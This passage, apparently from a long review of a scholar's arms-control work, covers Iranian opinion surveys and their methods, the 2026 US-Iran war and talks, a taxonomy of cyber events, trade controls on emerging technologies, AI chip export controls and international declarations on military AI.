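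That same month, all 54 Republican senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal. The contrast with the 2014 Republican respondents fits Gallagher's view that domestic politics can block agreements the public would accept. But the simulations show what Americans might think after studying the question, and they are weak evidence of how Americans would vote, because few voters get a balanced briefing.

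Gallagher publicly supported the deal. Her CV lists an article called "A Diplomatic Masterpiece", dated the day negotiators announced the deal, and a 2020 commentary that used survey results to urge European governments to work harder to save it. The CV also lists two presentations of her Iranian survey findings to the State Department in 2021.

### The case against regime change by air power

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and this time one of their goals was to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Jackson (2026) recounts in *An Unlearned Lesson* that Israel killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei on the first day and that Trump told Iranians to take over their government. In April, Gallagher, Ramsay and Samuel Hickey published a response, *Trump's regime change fantasies never stood a chance*, in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. They argued that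 the pro-American uprising Trump was counting on did not have a large base of support in Iran.

By then, CISSM had run 22 surveys in Iran since 2014. The authors pooled the 15 surveys from 2014 to 2024 that included a standard question about views of the United States, because a single survey would have contained too few pro-American Iranians to study as a group. The pooled surveys had 14,959 respondents. The share who viewed the United States favorably fell from 26.5% before the US withdrawal from the JCPOA to 14.3% afterward.

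| | Favorable to US, before | Unfavorable, before | Favorable to US, after | Unfavorable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the BBC or Voice of America | 46.2% | 20.5% | 40.1% | 17.1% |
| Have a bachelor's degree or higher | 44.7% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| Say sanctions hurt ordinary people greatly | 68.8% | 52.4% | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The favorable group was also richer, more concentrated in Tehran, and more likely to think that Iranian officials did not care about people like them. But many of its members liked Americans and disliked the American government. In the surveys before the withdrawal that asked about each separately, 87.7% of the group viewed the American people favorably and only 34.3% viewed the government favorably. After the withdrawal, 32.0% were favorable to both.

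They were more supportive of the JCPOA than other Iranians, though before 2018 they were split almost evenly between wanting a president who would negotiate and one who would refuse to compromise. After 2018, 78.6% of them considered the missile program important, and 22.5% wanted nuclear weapons, compared with 34.2% of the unfavorable group. About six in ten thought Iran should respond to violations of its sovereignty to deter future attacks.

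The authors conclude that maximum pressure alienated nearly half of the Iranians who were friendly to the United States, and that it was "a poor gamble" to expect bombing to lead to a popular overthrow. The data show that people who liked the United States were a minority and that many of them disagreed with its policy, but the rest of the argument is less well supported.

The article reports no question about whether people would welcome an attack or join a revolt. It rightly warns against confusing anger at the Islamic Republic with affection for the United States, but it mostly studies the people who like the United States, and they need not be the ones most likely to rebel. An uprising also does not need a majority. Even 14.3% of Iranian adults is several million people, and whether they could bring down the government would depend heavily on their organization and the loyalty of the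 security forces, which these surveys do not measure.

The pooled data end in March 2024, before both wars and before the protests of January 2026, in which more than 2,000 people may have died. The withdrawal also may not have caused all of the fall in favorability after 2018. Some Iranians may have become more reluctant to tell a stranger on the phone that they liked the United States.

No successful uprising followed the bombing, as the authors' account would predict. But that could also have happened if most Iranians hated the government but were afraid of being shot.

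### Can a telephone poll find out what Iranians think?

The strongest objection to all of these findings is that people in an authoritarian state may hide their opinions, or refuse to take part. Surveys that use a different method give very different results. GAMAAN, a polling institute in the Netherlands, distributes anonymous questionnaires online, partly through Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship. The American Foreign Policy Council reported that about 70% of respondents in GAMAAN's 2024 survey opposed the continuation of the Islamic Republic. In CISSM's polling that year, 80% disagreed that another form of government should replace it, according to the commentator Noah Carl (2026) in *Do Iranians Overwhelmingly Oppose the Regime?*

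In September 2025 the two organizations also polled Iranians within days of each other. In GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), which drew on 30,372 respondents, 44% of the weighted sample blamed the Islamic Republic for starting the war and 33% blamed Israel. About 47% agreed that Iran should stop enriching uranium to prevent another war, according to GAMAAN's *Attitudes on Foreign and Military Policies Related to the War*. This seems to conflict with CISSM's survey, in which 75% rejected ending enrichment, although CISSM asked about ending it permanently in exchange for sanctions relief. After the 2026 war, GAMAAN (2026) found that about 38% had supported foreign military intervention both before and after the war. This is at least some evidence of the constituency that Gallagher and her co-authors say there was never any evidence for.

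The authors dismiss such polls because respondents choose to take part and may come from a narrow group, such as users of one VPN. A sample of 30,000 does not solve this problem if people who use censorship-evading software are unusually hostile to the government. As an example, Carl compares GAMAAN's 2020 report that a third of Iranians were atheists, humanists or without religion with the World Values Survey, in which only 4% said religion was "not at all important" in their lives. The questions differ, and fear could have affected the second figure, but the gap is large.

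In its note, CISSM also responds to the objection that fear kept respondents from answering honestly. Between 2.0% and 5.7% of respondents in three 2019 surveys agreed with the government's stated position on everything, as did 3.1% in 2021. This shows that respondents were not just reciting propaganda. But complaining about the economy is much safer than calling for a new system of government, so someone could speak freely about the economy and still lie about wanting a new system.

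According to the note, Gallup's and CISSM's 2021 results were also within four points of each other on major questions such as approval of President Raisi. This agreement suggests the fieldwork was sound, but it is weaker evidence that respondents weren't afraid to answer candidly, because Gallup used similar methods.

A better test is the list experiment, which lets people report an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Typically, half the sample hears a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone says only how many statements they agree with. If the two groups average 2.00 and 2.45, about 45% agree with the sensitive statement. In the 2025 survey, 52% said directly that they trusted the authorities of the Islamic Republic, while two list experiments gave estimates of 44.1% and 46.5%. Gallagher and colleagues infer that reluctance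 to express distrust accounts for 5 to 8 points of the 52%.

That estimate is very rough. With 500 people hearing each list and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be around 12 points, so the true effect of fear could be anywhere from zero to nearly 20 points. The method also cannot correct for people who hang up. But refusals alone probably cannot explain the gap with GAMAAN. Suppose that half of the people CISSM tried to reach in 2024 did not respond, and that all of them wanted to replace the Islamic Republic. Then 40% of the whole group would still have rejected replacing it, while at most 30% in GAMAAN's poll did not oppose its continuation. Some respondents must also have misled CISSM, or GAMAAN must have overcounted dissidents, unless the difference in wording matters a great deal.

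Fear of the government would distort different answers in different directions. Khamenei had declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam, so people who told a stranger that they wanted a bomb were contradicting official doctrine. Fear is therefore a poor explanation for the 51%. It could more easily inflate reported trust in the authorities, opposition to ending enrichment, and dislike of the United States. Changes over time are more reliable than the levels in any one survey, as long as people's level of fear stays the same between surveys.

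### Where the war and the talks stand

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on April 8, 2026, and on June 18 they signed a memorandum on ending the war. It gave them until August 17 to reach agreement on Iran's nuclear program and sanctions, but they made too little progress, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

The war was unpopular in the United States. In *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) reviewed American polls from March and April and found that support approached 50% in some polls at first, then fell after the first week. Majorities thought the United States had attacked before exhausting diplomacy.

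On November 12, Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President Vance, who had been involved in the talks, to focus on domestic issues. The next day, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran is believed to store its 60% enriched uranium. The agency asked for access to count the material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran suspended inspections of the bombed sites after the 2025 war, so outsiders cannot confirm how much is there.

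In early December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said his country was still willing to negotiate but did not trust the United States. He wanted Washington either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take confidence-building measures first. Iranians expressed similar views to Gallagher's team in 2025, when 51% wanted to wait until Iran was confident that the United States sought a mutually beneficial agreement, and another 30% wanted credible assurances against attack. Only 9% were willing to resume talks without conditions.

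## Which arms-control lessons does she apply to cyber, AI and other technologies?

Like uranium enrichment, some biology experiments have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Research on how a virus spreads may help scientists design a vaccine or help someone make the virus spread faster. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2007), Steinbruner, Gallagher and two colleagues proposed that governments license the scientists and laboratories doing such research, and that independent experts review each project before it starts. A local committee would review most projects, including ones that might make a fairly harmless microbe dangerous. A national body would review riskier work with pathogens already on government control lists, such as anthrax. An international body, which has not been created, would review the few projects that could endanger the whole world, such as experiments with smallpox.

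Gallagher and Steinbruner took a similar approach to space in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* (2008). They argued that the United States could not protect its satellites by dominating space, because satellites are easier to attack than to defend, and that it would do better to negotiate rules against attacking or interfering with them. In 2023 Gallagher and Jaganath Sankaran wrote a report on how to keep advances in military space technology from undermining strategic stability. Technological advances can both help and harm. According to CISSM's *Fall 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Sankaran and Steve Fetter found that small satellites could improve verification, while space-based radar and machine learning could make countries less confident that they can hide their nuclear weapons.

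### Sorting cyberattacks by their effects

People use the word "cyberattack" for everything from a stolen password to a blackout, which makes it hard to agree on what to prohibit. Charles Harry and Gallagher proposed more precise terms in *A Proposed Hierarchical Taxonomy for Assessing the Primary Effects of Cyber Events* (2018). They classify each event by its primary effect, which is what the intruder did directly to the target's computers, data or equipment. Disruptive events interfere with the target's operations, and exploitive events steal information. The classification does not depend on the intruder's identity or motives, which investigators may never establish.

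| Type | Category | What the intruder does |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive | Message manipulation | Changes what the target tells its audience, for example by defacing a website |
| Disruptive | External denial of service | Overwhelms the target's systems with traffic from outside |
| Disruptive | Internal denial of service | Disables systems from inside the target's network |
| Disruptive | Data attack | Deletes, alters or encrypts data |
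| Disruptive | Physical attack | Makes equipment malfunction or break |
| Exploitive | Sensors | Steals data from devices such as card readers |
| Exploitive | End hosts | Steals data from users' computers or phones |
| Exploitive | Network infrastructure | Steals data through routers and similar equipment |
| Exploitive | Application servers | Steals data from the servers behind websites and other services |
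| Exploitive | Data in transit | Intercepts data as it travels |

Harry and Gallagher applied the taxonomy to 2,431 publicly reported events from 2014 to 2016. Industries differed in how many events they suffered, in the balance between disruption and theft, and in the methods intruders used, so a hospital and a power company may need different defenses. Because the data include only publicly reported events, they probably understate theft. Website outages are easy to notice, but a company may never discover that someone copied its files, or may not disclose it.

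In December 2015, for example, hackers broke into three Ukrainian power companies and used the operators' controls to open circuit breakers, cutting off electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Under the taxonomy, this was a physical attack. The hackers also wiped some of the companies' computers, which was a data attack. Months earlier, they had been collecting passwords inside the companies' networks. If they had stopped there, the event would have been exploitive.

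### Why cyber agreements start with phone numbers

In 2017 a UN group of government experts failed to agree on how international law applies to cyber operations. Gallagher and Theresa Hitchens, a former director of the UN's disarmament research institute, responded in *Building Confidence in the Cybersphere* (2019). They thought governments could still make progress on confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Earlier UN and regional talks had endorsed several. Governments could name officials for other countries to call during an incident, explain their cyber policies, share information about threats, and cooperate when someone attacks a critical service such as electricity.

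These are modest steps compared with a treaty that limits weapons, but the usual methods of arms control work badly on software. Inspectors can count missiles because they are large, expensive and slow to build, whereas anyone can copy a program in seconds and store it anywhere. Many cyber weapons also depend on a software flaw that the target has not noticed. A government that showed such a weapon to inspectors would reveal the flaw, which the target could then fix. Companies also use many of the same tools to test their own defenses, so possessing one is weak evidence of hostile intent.

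It makes more sense to restrict what governments do with software, for instance by prohibiting attacks on power grids. The taxonomy could help countries describe a violation in the same terms. But it doesn't cover who was responsible, which governments would have to establish before they could enforce the rule.

### Four ways to control a technology

In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) examined how the United States could reduce the dangers of new dual-use technologies. They distinguished four approaches that governments have tried, three of which are denial-based controls that try to keep a technology away from chosen states or groups.

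In unilateral access denial, one country tries to keep a technology to itself. In 1946 Congress classified all information about making nuclear weapons and withheld it even from Britain and Canada, which had helped develop the bomb. American leaders thought they could corner the world's uranium supply and that Soviet engineers were too backward to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952.

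Under the "allies versus adversaries" approach, friendly countries share technology with one another and withhold it from rivals. The United States and its allies did this with advanced conventional military technology during the Cold War, but they often disagreed about what to withhold. Britain, for example, agreed to restrict sales of supercomputers to the Soviet bloc but disagreed with its allies about whether to restrict less advanced ones.

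The "suppliers against seekers" approach brings together everyone who can supply a technology, including rivals. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union joined other exporters in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of equipment useful for making bombs. Such groups can slow the spread of weapons, but the countries they exclude resent them and may build their own industries, as India did in response to controls on missile technology.

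The fourth approach is cooperative management, in which countries share access to a technology under agreed rules of use and show that they comply through safeguards or transparency. The main example is the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they were promised help with civilian nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by the countries that had nuclear weapons.

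Gallagher and colleagues conclude that cooperative management of nuclear technology was weaker than some people wanted, but more stable and successful than denial-based controls on conventional military technology. Denial slowed determined countries but rarely stopped them. The comparison slightly understates the value of denial, because export controls reinforced the NPT and so contributed to the success of cooperative management. Nuclear weapons are also easier to control than computers, because they require uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce and possible to track.

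### What the report concluded about five technologies

The authors call a control feasible if it has a reasonable chance of preventing misuse without serious practical problems, and desirable if it would probably reduce security risks without unnecessarily harming other interests, such as trade and research. They used seven considerations to judge denial-based controls on five technologies. The first three mainly affect feasibility and the other four desirability. Their analysis of computer vision, a branch of AI that interprets images, went roughly as follows.

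| Consideration | Computer vision |
|---|---|
| What is it made of? | Hardware and software, but most of the innovation is in software, which is hard to stop at a border |
| How hard is it to make? | Companies around the world already make it, and adapting a product to a new use takes little work |
| How developed and widespread is it? | Products are widely on sale, and most organizations in the field make products rather than do research |
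| What are its civilian and military uses? | Transport, manufacturing and health care, but also facial recognition and analysis of satellite images |
| What might it disrupt? | Privacy, especially where repressive governments use it for surveillance |
| Who has a stake in it? | Mostly companies, some of which wanted controls because of concerns about privacy and data security |
| What is its scientific promise? | High enough that the authors thought it might strengthen the case for controls |

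They judged controls on computer vision desirable but not feasible. To stop repressive governments from misusing it, they favored agreements about data or permitted uses. They also suggested that developers might write software that won't run for unauthorized users, but called this idea speculative.

By contrast, controls on some parts of quantum computing, quantum sensing and advanced navigation were feasible for a while, because those parts depended on rare materials or equipment, or on expertise that few people had. But the security risks were not clear enough to persuade the companies and scientists who expected to benefit from the technologies to accept controls.

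Only hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver, qualified as both feasible and desirable to control. They need special materials and rare test facilities, and they have few civilian uses. But the United States, Russia and China have worked on them for decades, so it is too late to deny them to Russia or China. Controls therefore make sense only for nonproliferation, which means keeping other countries from getting the weapons. To make war among the three leaders less likely, the paper recommends arms control and confidence-building measures instead.

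Even nonproliferation would require the three leaders to restrain their exports together, and their political relations were too poor for that in 2023. The United States was working on hypersonic technology with Australia, Russia was working with India, and China may have been working with North Korea. The authors therefore urge officials to choose an aim before choosing controls. If the United States tries to hold back China's technology, China has less reason to help keep dangerous technology from North Korea.

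The authors admit that their placement of the technologies is partly subjective and reflects the viewpoint of a US official concerned with national security. The considerations are not weighted, so two analysts could agree on every row of the table and still reach different conclusions. This is probably consistent with Gallagher's views on verification. The method is most useful for showing where people disagree.

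### How well has the judgment on AI aged?

The five technologies did not include AI as a whole, but in June 2023 the authors wrote that the most powerful stakeholders would consider controls on AI neither feasible nor desirable. They added that cooperative management would be the most feasible approach if more people came to want rules for responsible use.

The first part of this judgment was already doubtful when they published it. In October 2022 the Biden administration had restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The US government, one of the most powerful stakeholders, evidently thought denial was both feasible and desirable. The paper mentions the chip controls in its discussion of quantum computing, but it treats AI mainly as software. Chips are a promising target by the paper's own first consideration, because only a few companies can make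 the best ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

Later events better fit the pattern Gallagher and colleagues had described in the report, in which the United States tightens controls for security and then loosens them because of the costs. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, but American chip companies objected to losing Chinese customers. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved buyers in China if the US government got 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case.

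As of December 2026, China produces the best AI models that anyone can download, and they are some months behind the best American models. The chip controls clearly have not kept advanced AI out of China. It is much harder to tell how large the gap would be without the controls.

Defenders of denial think that even a short lead could be very valuable. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), arguing that a temporary lead could become a lasting one because AI may help build better AI. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, but his argument is a serious one regardless. The report's judgment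 that denial is "a stopgap solution at best" is based on technologies that did not speed up their own development.

Denial also does not require China's consent, and there is some evidence that it hurts Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money.

Support for regulating AI has grown since 2023, as the authors thought it might. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). In the United States, three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). However,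 governments mostly regulate the companies that operate in their own markets. Rivals such as the United States and China have not yet adopted cooperative management, which would mean accepting common rules and showing each other that they were following them.

### Cooperative management needs verification too

Because people can copy and hide software, it is hard to deny it to a rival and hard to verify an agreement about it. Under the NPT, inspectors can measure uranium and look for missing material, but nobody can count the copies of an AI model. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that a technology's use is harder to verify than its possession, and that responding to violations is especially difficult. They do not explain how inspectors would check an agreement on AI.

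The history of biological weapons shows the danger of arms control without verification. Gallagher and her co-authors count cooperative controls on biology among those whose benefits outweighed their costs. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program for years after signing it.

Gallagher could reply that verification only needs to detect violations that matter militarily. This standard is reasonable for nuclear tests because experts can estimate what a country would learn from a small explosion. It is harder to apply to AI because experts disagree about which capabilities would be decisive and how quickly a country could develop them in secret.

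If cooperative management of AI is possible, it will probably depend on chips, the same physical bottleneck that denial depends on. A large AI system needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so an agreement could require countries to declare their big data centers and let inspectors visit. Inspectors would still need some way to find out what the chips were doing, and governments would worry about spying.

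### Military AI

In March 2024 CISSM also co-hosted a meeting of countries that had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States had announced a year earlier. The declaration asks governments to keep humans accountable, obey the laws of war and weigh risks against benefits. According to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 161 representatives of 60 countries attended in person or online, and 54 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of the meeting. The participants planned working groups on accountability, oversight and assurance, and discussed how biased data could lead a system to mistake civilians for combatants.

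Principles like these do not specify what a programmer or a commander should do. Gallagher lists a 2024 State Department contract for $160,817 to develop "actionable guidance" for responsible military uses of AI. The money came from the department's V-Fund, which supports work on verification.

Lindsay Rand, who co-wrote the trade-controls report, has advised against bringing AI into high-level nuclear talks too early. In an analysis that CISSM summarized, she warned that adding AI to meetings such as the NPT review conference could make already difficult diplomacy harder. She would prefer separate forums where technical experts can discuss AI and nuclear weapons.

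Countries have found it easier to agree on principles than on obligations. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) describes the US-led declaration and the statements from a separate series of international summits on military AI as voluntary. The United States and China both declined to join the declaration of the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the UN General Assembly has agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026.
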